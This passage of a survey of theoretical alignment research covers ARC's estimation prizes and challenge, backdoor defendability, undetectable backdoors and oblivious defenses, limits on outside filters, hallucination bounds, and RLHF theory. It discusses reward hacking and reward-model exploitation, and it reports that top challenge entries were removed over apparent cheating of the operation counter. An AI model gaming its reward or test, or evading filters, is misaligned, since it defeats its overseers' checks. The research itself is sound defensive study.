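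Neyman proved that, unless P = PP, no fast estimator can satisfy ARC's other conditions and also return a non-negative estimate of f(x) whenever π proves that f is non-negative on every input. (PP contains problems such as deciding whether more than half of all possible coin-toss sequences make a program accept, and theorists believe it is far larger than P.) ARC then adopted a weaker condition, requiring the estimate for a particular x to be non-negative if π contains a proof for that x.

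### The matrix completion prize

In 2023 ARC ran into the same difficulty with variances. Suppose a network layer multiplies n independent random inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, by a matrix A. The covariances of its outputs are the entries of AAᵀ. Computing all of them takes a lot of work, so a fast estimator would compute only some and use default values for the rest.

Suppose three outputs each have variance 1. The first and second have covariance 0.9, as do the second and third, but nobody has computed the covariance of the first and third. The presumption of independence sets it to 0. The variance of "first minus second plus third" is then 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6, which is impossible. The missing covariance must be at least 0.62. A matrix that gives no combination a negative variance is called positive semidefinite (PSD), and filling in missing entries so that the result is PSD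 is a completion problem.

ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for each of two questions:

1. Given m entries of an n × n matrix, including the diagonal, can an algorithm decide in time roughly nm whether any PSD completion exists?
2. Given A and a set of m positions, can an algorithm find, in time roughly nm, a PSD matrix that agrees with AAᵀ at those positions?

Each entry of AAᵀ takes about n multiplications, so computing the m known entries directly takes roughly nm. "Roughly" here ignores factors logarithmic in n or in the precision, meaning how far below zero an eigenvalue may fall. A proof that the task is infeasible, under any hardness assumption in the literature, would also have won. Entrants therefore knew what counted as an answer and could check their own without consulting ARC, which had not been true in 2022.

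Nobody won either prize. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* lists three partial awards of $500, to Elad Hazan, to Som Bagchi with Jacob Stavrianos, and to Shalev Ben-David. Their work pointed to the precision requirement as the obstacle. In a comment under *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, Bagchi and Stavrianos noted that a natural approach is to fill the missing entries with zeros and then find the sign of the smallest eigenvalue, but that fast methods converge to this eigenvalue slowly. They said this suggested but did not prove that the first question is hard. In an update to the same post, Christiano wrote that he now strongly suspected the logarithmic version of the first question to be unsolvable, and advised people not to start on it.

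A few months later, Angell (2024), in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*, solved both problems with running times that grow polynomially in the inverse of the allowed error. If that error shrinks from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, a factor proportional to its inverse grows a hundredfold, while a logarithmic factor only doubles.

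ARC learned from the prize's failure and gave up the requirement that one completed matrix be safe for every combination of outputs at once. Under the relaxed condition, the estimator may leave the missing covariance at 0 and has to revise the matrix only once an argument shows that "first minus second plus third" must have non-negative variance. The work ARC paid $1,500 for changed its definition of the goal more clearly than the work it had paid $274,000 for.

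### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The search for an estimator assumes that there are explanations to find. In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Neyman set out to turn that assumption into a statement that could be true or false. He starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, nobody would accept that as luck.

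The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every gate maps different inputs to different outputs, so the whole circuit does too. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits to 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which reads C and an advice string π and satisfies both of these conditions:

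- For every C with property P, there is an advice string of length polynomial in the size of C that makes V accept.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

P(C) would be an outrageous coincidence if the circuit behaved like a random shuffling of its inputs. With n = 10, the inputs are 30-bit strings, and about a million of them end in ten zeros. Under a random shuffling, the output for each of these also ends in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024. The expected number of such outputs is about 1,024, and the probability of none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet the circuit that flips every bit has the property, since it turns trailing zeros into ones. The reason is obvious in this case, and the conjecture is that whenever a circuit has the property, there is a reason that fits in a short string.

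For concreteness, ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly chosen wires and applies one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

V is allowed to accept some circuits that lack the property, and sometimes it has to. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the remaining 2n. With n = 10, there are only 1,024 ways to get a hit, each with probability 1/1,024, so the property holds with probability about 37 percent. V has to accept every such circuit that has the property. The unchanged bits are the only visible structure in these circuits, so V will also accept many that lack the property. This doesn't violate the second condition, because almost no random circuit leaves a block of bits unchanged.

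ARC arrived at this wording after two failed versions. In the first, the circuits had a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the output was always 1. But a verifier could test such a circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it saw only 1s, without any explanation. ARC then tried circuits from 2n bits to n bits that never output all zeros, where sampling may not find an exception even if there are many. Both versions also relied on ordinary random circuits, which do not behave like random functions. In some natural models most deep ones compute a constant, so the "coincidence" would be common. The current wording uses reversible circuits because theorists conjecture that random ones behave like random permutations.

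If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the statement would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which says that "no" answers to NP problems also have short proofs. This is because testing P(C) is as hard as testing whether a formula is unsatisfiable. Given any circuit D on n bits, build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit blocks x, y and z, leaves them unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z starts as all zeros, it stays all zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the property holds if and only if D is unsatisfiable. (ARC's footnote mistakenly says "satisfiable" here.) Most theorists doubt that NP = coNP, so the conjecture needs the allowance for errors on random circuits to be plausible.

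A trained network makes far fewer errors on its training data than a random one, and ARC regards this as the same kind of surprising fact as the one in the conjecture. If the conjecture is true, a suitable V would check heuristic arguments much as Lean checks proofs, and finding it would be a step toward the estimator ARC has wanted since 2022. If the conjecture is false for reasons other than a flaw in its wording, ARC says it might lose faith that trained networks have explanations in its sense and change direction.

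ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. Disproving it would also be hard. If NP = coNP, an exact checker for P(C) exists, and it meets both conditions as long as random circuits rarely have the property. An unconditional disproof would therefore show that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. ARC presents no partial result in either direction. It is more practical to propose a particular V and let others try to fool it. ARC also warns that some V might make the conjecture true even though its advice strings describe no structure and so explain nothing.

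### Backdoors and learning

The obfuscated simulator from the 2022 contest raised a narrower question: when can a defender who sees a whole function detect that someone has tampered with it? The Alignment Research Center studied this in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano and co-authors. Cryptographers had already shown, under standard assumptions, that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test detects. Christiano and co-authors gave the attacker less freedom, in the following game:

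1. The attacker picks a function f from some class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker produces a second function f* in the class that differs from f at x* but agrees with f on all but a tiny fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The class is efficiently defendable if some polynomial-time defender is right with high probability whenever ε is below a threshold that shrinks no faster than polynomially. Because the trigger is chosen at random, the attacker cannot hide it in a part of the input space prepared in advance.

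Any class that is efficiently PAC learnable is also efficiently defendable. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and runs the learner on these examples. Even if that function is f*, the labels almost certainly match those of f, so the learned rule is close to f. The defender then compares the rule with the received function on the suspicious input and flags the input if they disagree. With unlimited computing power, learnability and defendability nearly coincide, because the VC dimension, a measure of a class's complexity, essentially determines both.

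Christiano and co-authors show that when computing power is limited, a class can be efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, if certain cryptography is secure. The class they construct to show this is artificial, but they conjecture that some natural class is also efficiently defendable and not efficiently PAC learnable. They also prove that the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, assuming that strong program obfuscation exists.

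Decision trees show how this could happen. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and outputs a value when it reaches a leaf. Consider trees with at most 1,000 leaves and uniformly random inputs. A leaf at depth 17 receives one input in 2¹⁷, so all leaves at depth 17 or more together receive less than 1 percent of inputs. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth 16 or less in both f and f*. The two trees then read at most 32 bits of the trigger, and every input that matches it on those bits gets the same two conflicting outputs. The functions would therefore differ on at least one input in 2³², about four billion. If the attacker may change fewer inputs than that, the trigger must, 99 times in 100, land on a leaf of f* at depth 17 or more. The defender can check for this by following the input down f* and counting the bits read.

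When the paper appeared, no polynomial-time algorithm was known for learning such trees from uniformly random examples. The defender does better because it can inspect the tree, while a learner sees only inputs and outputs. If defence were possible only where learning is, a defender with access to the whole function could do little better than retrain a copy from examples. The counting argument fails for other input distributions because two shallow leaves may overlap in a region that almost no inputs reach.

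No one can currently prove the conjecture unconditionally, because every class of this kind would be efficiently learnable if P = NP. "Natural" also has no mathematical definition, so theorists would have to agree that the class in a proposed solution is natural.

### From explanations to a scoreboard

An explanation of a network should at least let its owner predict what the network does on average, or how often it does something rare. The competing method is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs. If a network behaves harmfully on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs will miss it 99.9 percent of the time. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC compared ways to estimate such small probabilities in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using small language models. They found that importance sampling, which concentrates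 the test inputs where the rare output is more likely and corrects for this afterwards, did better than methods that extrapolate from the network's internal activations, and that both did better than plain sampling.

By 2026 ARC was describing its goal as "mechanistic estimation competitive with sampling", where mechanistic means calculating from a network's weights without running it on random inputs. For example, an artificial neuron might multiply two inputs by weights 3 and 4, add the results and replace a negative sum with zero. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the sum is normal with standard deviation 5, and the average output is 5/√(2π), or 1.995. This takes one line of calculation, whereas averaging 10,000 sampled runs typically leaves an error of about 0.03. In deeper layers the inputs are no longer normal or independent, so the formula becomes an approximation,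 and its errors build up from layer to layer.

ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited the public to write better estimation algorithms. Each algorithm received the weights of a random network and a limit on arithmetic operations, and had to estimate the network's average output over normally distributed inputs. The score depended on the mean squared error. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, and could have AI models write their code. ARC described its earlier prizes as "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda", and it welcomed the chance to make progress on a core problem by improving a score.

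Later rounds were to have at least $100,000 in prizes, some for the best score and some for the best algorithmic idea in a technical report. jamesrahenry, a participant, puts the pool at $50,000 for Phase 1 and $100,000 for Phase 2. In *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, AIcrowd, the company that hosts the contest, offered further awards of $500 to $5,000 for community contributions.

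Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, with a budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations, enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. When the phase closed in August, the public leaderboard had at least 147 entries. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) gives the fullest account of the entrants' methods, compiled from their own write-ups with the help of a language model. When it was written, the organisers had not announced the results on held-out networks, but they had removed the top two entries, whose errors were far below anything a published method could explain. ARC had warned at the start that entrants could cheat the operation counter.

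The best published entries relied mostly on running the network. They replaced random inputs with a fixed, very evenly spread set of 66,048 directions, skipped neurons that hardly ever fire, and used fast matrix multiplication. The score multiplies each error by a factor for the computation used, so lower is better. Team Puffi scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ with this kind of approach plus a correction calculated from the weights. Its purely mechanistic entry scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, about 18 times higher. Another entrant, Kellen Heraty, proved that for an idealised infinitely wide network, no fixed set of 66,048 directions with non-negative weights can beat the evenly spread one by more than about 0.02 percent.

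ARC had said it strongly expected the best algorithms not to sample at all. The published Phase 1 entries are evidence against this at that size and budget, but not against using the weights, since the skipping and the correction both depend on them. Mechanistic methods did improve, and Team Puffi's reduced the last-layer error by 77 percent compared with a version of ARC's own approach. A participant called trim_qewas tested the limit of the simplest mechanistic approach by supplying the true means and covariances at every layer, and scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. Even perfect knowledge of those quantities would therefore have cut the best published score by less than half.

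These networks also suited ARC's own methods poorly, because those methods beat sampling on wide networks but break down as depth grows. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes networks that are 1,024 neurons wide and only 16 layers deep. The budget of 2⁴¹ operations is again enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs. The deadline was 17 October 2026.

All of these networks have random weights, so they contain no latent knowledge to elicit. ARC plans to solve this case first and then adapt the method to each step of training, but it acknowledges in its announcement that even the first stage is incomplete.

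## 2022 to 2026: impossibility results from theorists

An impossibility result is a theorem that no method of a given kind can meet a given goal under stated assumptions. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center offered to pay for a proof that its matrix task was infeasible, but nobody supplied one. Theorists working on other safety questions have often found such proofs. AISI asks for more of them, and one of its subproblems is to find tasks that developers want done but for which a weak verifier questioning a strong prover provably cannot guarantee safety.

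### How much people and AI systems must tell each other

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Aran Nayebi, treats alignment as a conversation that has to end in agreement. Nayebi first circulated the analysis in February 2025, and the AAAI conference published the latest version in March 2026. The analysis builds on Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that rational people who start from the same probabilities, and who know each other's current opinions, cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. Nayebi drops the assumption that they start from the same probabilities.

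The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective has D possible situations, each with a score from 0 to 1. Nobody knows which situation is real. Each agent starts with a prior, meaning its own probabilities for the situations, and private information that rules some of them out. The agents then exchange messages and revise their probabilities. They succeed when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

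Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, every procedure must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, however much computing power the agents have. The N² factor arises because every pair of the N agents has to agree.

A small example shows where the logarithm comes from. Two reviewers each hold a private score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the objective is the average of the two scores. Each tells the other which of 64 equal intervals contains her score, which takes 6 bits each, or 12 in total. Their estimates of the average then never differ by more than 0.008. If the tolerance is 0.01, no procedure that always succeeds can use fewer than 12 bits, because 11 bits allow only 2,048 different conversations and the task needs at least 2,500. Making the tolerance a hundred times finer adds only about 13 bits.

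The bound is modest when there are few objectives. With 1,000 objectives, ten agents and a tolerance of 0.01, and taking the unstated constant factor as 1, it is about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes. Someone who gave one yes-or-no rating every ten seconds would need about 1,800 hours to supply them. The bound becomes prohibitive when the number of objectives, M, is astronomically large. This could happen if each situation needs its own objective, for instance, since a hundred yes-or-no features describe 2¹⁰⁰ situations. This is why Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but the theorem does not show that human values are that numerous or that they resist compression. The bound also counts all bits equally, although a bit that a model learns from existing text costs far less than one from a paid rater.

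Nayebi also proves that agreement is possible. In the paper's algorithm, the agents exchange messages until they share a prior, then continue until they agree. This takes at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. The factor D is unavoidable for one natural class of procedures, in which each bit changes the likelihoods only by a bounded factor and the agents first settle on a common prior in a prescribed way.

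These agents can compute anything instantly. If they instead have to estimate each other's opinions by sampling, the guarantee becomes far worse. For two agents with a common prior, one objective and very loose tolerances (ε = δ = ½), Nayebi's formula gives a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the universe has about 80 digits. But the formula is an upper limit on the time one particular procedure takes, so it does not show that two such agents need nearly that many steps.

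The lower bound for sampling agents concerns rare events. If two agents' priors differ only on an event with a one-in-a-billion chance, they may need on the order of a billion samples before they begin to talk. Nayebi infers that some reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces, meaning that an AI system will somewhere score well in a way its developers did not intend. However, an event that rare changes the average of a score between 0 and 1 by at most about one part in a billion, so agents can often meet the agreement criterion without noticing it. The result matters for objectives defined so that the rare event counts, which Nayebi's framework allows.

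Nayebi calls the model a best case because noise, deceit and limited reasoning can make agreement even harder. But the lower bound holds for specially chosen objectives, and the objectives people care about may be easier to agree on.

Nayebi names several ways around the bounds:

- People can agree on a short list of objectives, or compress, delegate or gradually disclose the rest.
- Testers can concentrate on the situations where a failure would be dangerous, and search for those adversarially, instead of covering every situation evenly.
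- Designers can build procedures with several rounds of interaction that exploit the structure of a task.
- Agents can settle for agreeing on the best action, or on a measure of risk, when they do not need the full expected score.

In follow-up work, Nayebi proposes five objectives for corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. The objectives are in strict order of priority, with the system's task last, so no gain on the task can justify disabling the off switch.

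### Checking an arbitrary program

Even with a short list of objectives, developers would still need to know whether a given system meets it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no algorithm can decide this for arbitrary AI models. They rely on Henry Rice's 1953 theorem, which concerns any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. The theorem states that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

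*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which turns any perfect alignment checker into a solution to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. The proof starts with an assistant Q that we know is aligned, and any other program X with an input w. It then constructs a new program that runs X on w, ignores the result, and answers the user exactly as Q would.

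If X eventually stops, the new program behaves like Q and is aligned. If X runs forever, the new program never answers anyone, and we count that as not aligned. We could therefore use the checker to decide whether X stops, which no algorithm can do in every case. If we instead count silent programs as aligned, the same proof works with a misaligned program in place of Q. Melo and colleagues propose settling the status of silent programs by definition, counting a system as aligned only if it always finishes in a finite number of steps.

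The proof assumes that X can run forever, so it fails if there is a time limit. A language model with a fixed maximum length for prompts and answers computes a finite table, and in principle someone could check every row. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments and prompts of 1,000 fragments, the table has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ rows. The obstacle is the amount of computation this would take, which Rice's theorem does not cover. The theorem applies better to an agent that keeps extending its own notes and has no time limit. Nayebi's follow-up work similarly shows that no algorithm can verify that an arbitrary agent will stay safe forever, but a randomised polynomial-time audit can certify its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

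Developers can also avoid arbitrary programs. Melo and colleagues argue that alignment should be guaranteed by a system's architecture rather than imposed on a finished model. One way is to start from components already proved safe and combine them only by operations that preserve safety, so that each new system is also provably safe. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, and infinitely many systems can be built this way. The proof language Lean already handles halting like this, since by default it accepts a function only with a proof that it terminates.

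This approach rejects safe programs that nobody has managed to prove safe. It also requires a definition of safety that still holds when safe components are combined. If a company limits payments to €1,000 a day and has two payment agents, each proved never to spend more than €600 a day, the two together could still spend €1,200. Large language models present a more basic difficulty, because their behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers and nobody has a set of proved components from which to build a comparable system.

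### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

Language models hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that under certain conditions a model must hallucinate, at a rate that can be estimated from its training data.

Their setting is easier for a learner than real training. The training set consists of n documents drawn independently from one source, each document states at most one fact, and all the stated facts are true. The facts are arbitrary, so the data doesn't help a learner guess which unseen statements are true. One of their examples is a report of what a certain person ate for lunch, where and when. Far more possible reports of this kind are false than true.

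The theorem also assumes that the model is calibrated, or nearly so. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 percent chance. A language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in the source with that same frequency, on average.

Suppose the model has read a million lunch reports, half of which occur only once. By an old estimate of Turing's, the share of items seen exactly once is close to the chance that the next item will be new. So about half of future reports will be new, and a calibrated model has to give about half of its probability to reports it has not read. It cannot tell the true ones from the false, and nearly all of them are false. About half of the reports it generates will therefore be false. In exact terms, with probability at least 99 percent:

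false-statement rate ≥ (share of facts seen exactly once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (number of true facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

For the lunch reports, the third term is negligible and the last is 0.007. The bound is weaker for birthdays, because there are only 364 false dates for each true one. The third term is then 300/364, or 0.82, so the bound is uninformative unless more than 82 percent of birthdays occur exactly once.

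*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap with a theorem that includes prompts and counts "I don't know" as a valid answer. The proof shows that generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. It uses a test in which half of the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. The language model marks a statement as true if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. If the model marks a share e of the test wrongly, it generates falsehoods at a rate of at least 2e, minus two corrections that are usually small.

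The factor of 2 comes from both kinds of marking error. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the test, so if the marker passes it, the model generates it with more than twice that probability. If the marker fails a true statement, a calibrated model must give the source's probability for that statement to other statements below the threshold. Very little of it can go to true statements, so the rest goes to falsehoods. The corrections are the ratio of true statements to falsehoods and the amount of miscalibration at the threshold.

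The bound applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20 percent of 100 million training examples are birthdays that occur only once, a calibrated model errs on at least 18 percent of its responses. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of about 20 percent, so the bound is nearly tight.

The theorems do not cover every kind of falsehood. There is no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, since arithmetic follows rules, or to invent references to articles, since most articles appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that such errors have other causes, such as limits on what a model can store, and that better training methods or searching a database may fix them.

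Models can also decline to answer. A program that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never states a falsehood. It is badly calibrated as a model of human text, and the theorem does not apply to it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues limit the claim to base models, which are trained only to predict text.

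Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after further training because most tests reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know", so guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If t is 90 percent, the penalty is 9 points, and a model that is 80 percent sure would lose a point on average by answering. (For a threshold of 75 percent they print a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

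In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) show that giving up calibration is not enough to stop a model from making false statements in the original setting, which has no prompts or abstentions. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. Hallucination requires innovation, and a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weakened as the training set grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would remove the problem. Das and Srivastava proved a bound that does not weaken with more data.

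In their model, however, all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. This rules out inference, such as when someone reads that Ann is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cem, and infers that Ann is older than Cem. The theorem therefore applies to facts about lunches and birthdays, but not to statements that follow from ones already seen.

### From detecting a backdoor to removing its effect

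Cryptographers have proved limits on what a defender can detect. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that an attacker can plant undetectable backdoors in a model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are cases in which no efficient filter placed around a model can reliably separate harmful prompts or answers from harmless ones.

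Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, study how to cancel a backdoor's effect without detecting whether the model contains one. A user who can do this gets correct answers without needing to know whether the backdoor exists. Their methods take inspiration from random self-reducibility, a property of some functions that lets one compute the value at any chosen input from the values at random inputs.

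The textbook example is parity. A model is given a row of 100 switches and should report whether an odd number of certain important switches are on. It is wrong on 1 percent of all settings, and an attacker has chosen which ones. To check a particular setting, the user flips a random selection of switches and asks the model about the result. She then asks about a second row in which only the switches she flipped are on. If the two answers differ, the number of important switches on in the original row is odd, and if they agree, it is even. Each row on its own is completely random, so the attacker's choice of bad settings gives him no advantage, and both answers are right at least 98 percent of the time. If the user repeats this with 15 fresh pairs of questions and takes the majority result, she is wrong less than once in a billion times, though she never learns whether the model had a backdoor.

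This works because the user knows what kind of function the model should compute, even though she does not know which switches matter. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their technique removes all backdoors when the correct labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one made up of a few strong regular patterns. Their constructions need only black-box access to the model. Nobody has shown that the correct answers to open-ended requests, such as drafting a contract, have this kind of structure.

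Changing the question allows a useful defence without contradicting the 2022 theorem. This differs from the Alignment Research Center's backdoor game, where the defender still has to decide whether a given input is a trigger.

### Worst cases, typical cases and dropped assumptions

Most of these results are worst-case theorems. Nayebi proves that some objectives take a lot of communication to agree on, and by Rice's theorem every checker fails on some program. A developer may never encounter such an objective or program. Worst cases matter most when someone is looking for them, such as an attacker planting a backdoor. Training falls between chance and attack, because nobody designs the system to defeat its checkers, but training can reward whatever gets past them.

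Unlike the other theorems, Kalai and Vempala's holds with probability at least 99 percent over the worlds and training sets in their model, whatever the learning algorithm, so a developer cannot hope that a typical case will be easier. She can avoid its conclusion only by giving up one of its assumptions, which is also the only way to avoid the others' conclusions without relying on luck.

| Result | What it rules out | What the reply gives up | Price of the reply |
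|---|---|---|---|
| Nayebi's lower bound | Cheap agreement on a vast number of objectives | Covering every objective | Somebody has to choose the few that count |
| Rice's theorem | One checker that is right about every program | Judging arbitrary programs | Some safe programs fail for lack of a proof |
| Kalai and Vempala's lower bound | A calibrated model with no false statements about arbitrary facts | Calibration | Some questions go unanswered |
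| Undetectable backdoors | An efficient test that finds every backdoor | Knowing whether there is a backdoor | The task must have a known, simple structure |
| Limits on filters | An efficient outside filter that stops all harmful content | Keeping judgement outside the model | Developers must make the model itself reliable |

The same reading applies to the lower bound for debate, to theorems about combining conflicting preferences, and to the claim by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues in *Position* that no system trained on human feedback can be tractable, robust and representative of diverse values at once.

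An impossibility result can also suggest new research. AISI observes that most encryption techniques require large circuits, and asks whether the results on undetectable backdoors would change for an AI system modeled as a small circuit that calls components nobody fully understands. If detecting backdoors is no longer hard in that model, tools that recover a network's top-level structure could expose backdoors that tests on inputs and outputs would miss.

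## 2023 to 2026: learning theory of human feedback and oversight

Debate depends on people giving useful answers to small questions. Learning theorists study how a training algorithm turns a limited number of such answers into behaviour. Since 2023 much of their work has been on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chatbots on people's preferences. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, which most people find easier than giving consistent marks. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model that scores responses, then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

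### What comparisons reveal

The standard model of such choices comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that a rater prefers y to another answer y′ with probability

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

If two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either. The rater picks an answer that is one point ahead 73 percent of the time, two points ahead 88 percent of the time, and three points ahead 95 percent of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

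Only differences enter the formula, so scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of 105 and 104. When raters compare only answers to the same prompt, the constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, so a medical answer that scores 8 isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore advises developers to judge a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and by the behaviour it leads to, and not to treat its raw scores as absolute.

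The size of a gap between two scores comes entirely from how often raters disagree, either with each other or with themselves. Suppose an AI agent can choose between a safe plan that leads to outcome B and a risky one that leads to A with probability 60 percent and to C otherwise. Raters prefer A to B 73 percent of the time and B to C 88 percent of the time. Under the formula, A is one point above B and C is two points below it, so the risky plan is worse than B by 0.2 points on average. But if a different curve described the raters, with A still one point above B but C only 1.4 points below it, the risky plan would be slightly better.

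Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that this problem is general. If the curve is unknown, the comparisons may not determine the best policy (the rule by which the agent picks its actions), even when there are only two candidate curves. The same is true if raters never make mistakes, because they would then always prefer A to B and B to C, and we could not tell from their choices whether the gamble is worth taking.

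### How many comparisons a learner needs

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer. In a language model, these features would be the output of the second-to-last layer. After n comparisons, the error in the fitted weights is on the order of √(d/n) in the directions that the comparisons cover.

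A small error of this kind does not guarantee good behaviour. If raters see an answer only once and it happens to win, its best-fitting score can be very high, and a chatbot that maximises the score will then always give that answer. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which picking the top-scoring one loses at least 0.1 points of true reward on average, however many comparisons there are. They connect this to an effect others had seen in experiments, in which the true reward first rises during training and then falls as the chatbot exploits errors in the reward model.

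A pessimistic learner keeps every reward function that is consistent with the data, within a margin of error, and rates each policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it. Rarely seen answers get low ratings because little is known about them. The loss falls to the order of √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover the answers that the best policy would give, and no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

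Wang and colleagues study a learner that can ask for new comparisons while it explores. They place an interface between the raters and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards. The interface works as follows:

1. It keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far.
2. When the algorithm needs the reward for something it has just done, the interface checks whether all functions in the set roughly agree, and if so it returns their value.
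3. Otherwise it has raters compare the new behaviour many times with one fixed reference. If the new behaviour wins 73 percent of the time, its reward is one point above the reference.

The algorithm needs no more trials than it would with direct rewards, and the number of comparisons depends on how complex the reward is, not on how long training runs. However, the bound on comparisons contains a factor of 1/α², where α is the slope, at its flattest relevant point, of the curve that converts reward differences into preference probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, with rewards between 0 and 1 per action, this factor is about 26 if raters compare single actions and about 485 million if they compare sequences of ten actions, because one sequence can be so much better than another that raters almost never disagree. The actual number of comparisons may be far below this upper bound,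 but the claim that preferences add "small or no extra costs" depends on what the raters compare.

Developers usually subtract a penalty when the chatbot moves away from the original model, measured by the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities. More recent results use this penalty to get much faster rates. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, with the penalty, regret grows like log T, where regret is the total amount a learner loses over T rounds compared with the best policy. In the classical setting, regret must grow at least like √T in the worst case.

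This doesn't contradict the classical bound, because the regret now refers to reward minus penalty. The penalty makes this objective curve smoothly around its maximum, so a small error in the estimated reward lowers the objective by only about the square of that error. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) extends these guarantees to preferences that need not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. It also shows that the learner can act on its current best estimate, without the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues needed, since the penalty already keeps it close to the original model's answers, and therefore also to that model's faults.

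Reward learning is also easier when preferences are clear. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives regret bounds for neural network reward models. The bounds improve when few comparisons are close calls, because a slightly wrong reward model still picks the best answer if that answer is much better than the alternatives.

### When the formula does not fit

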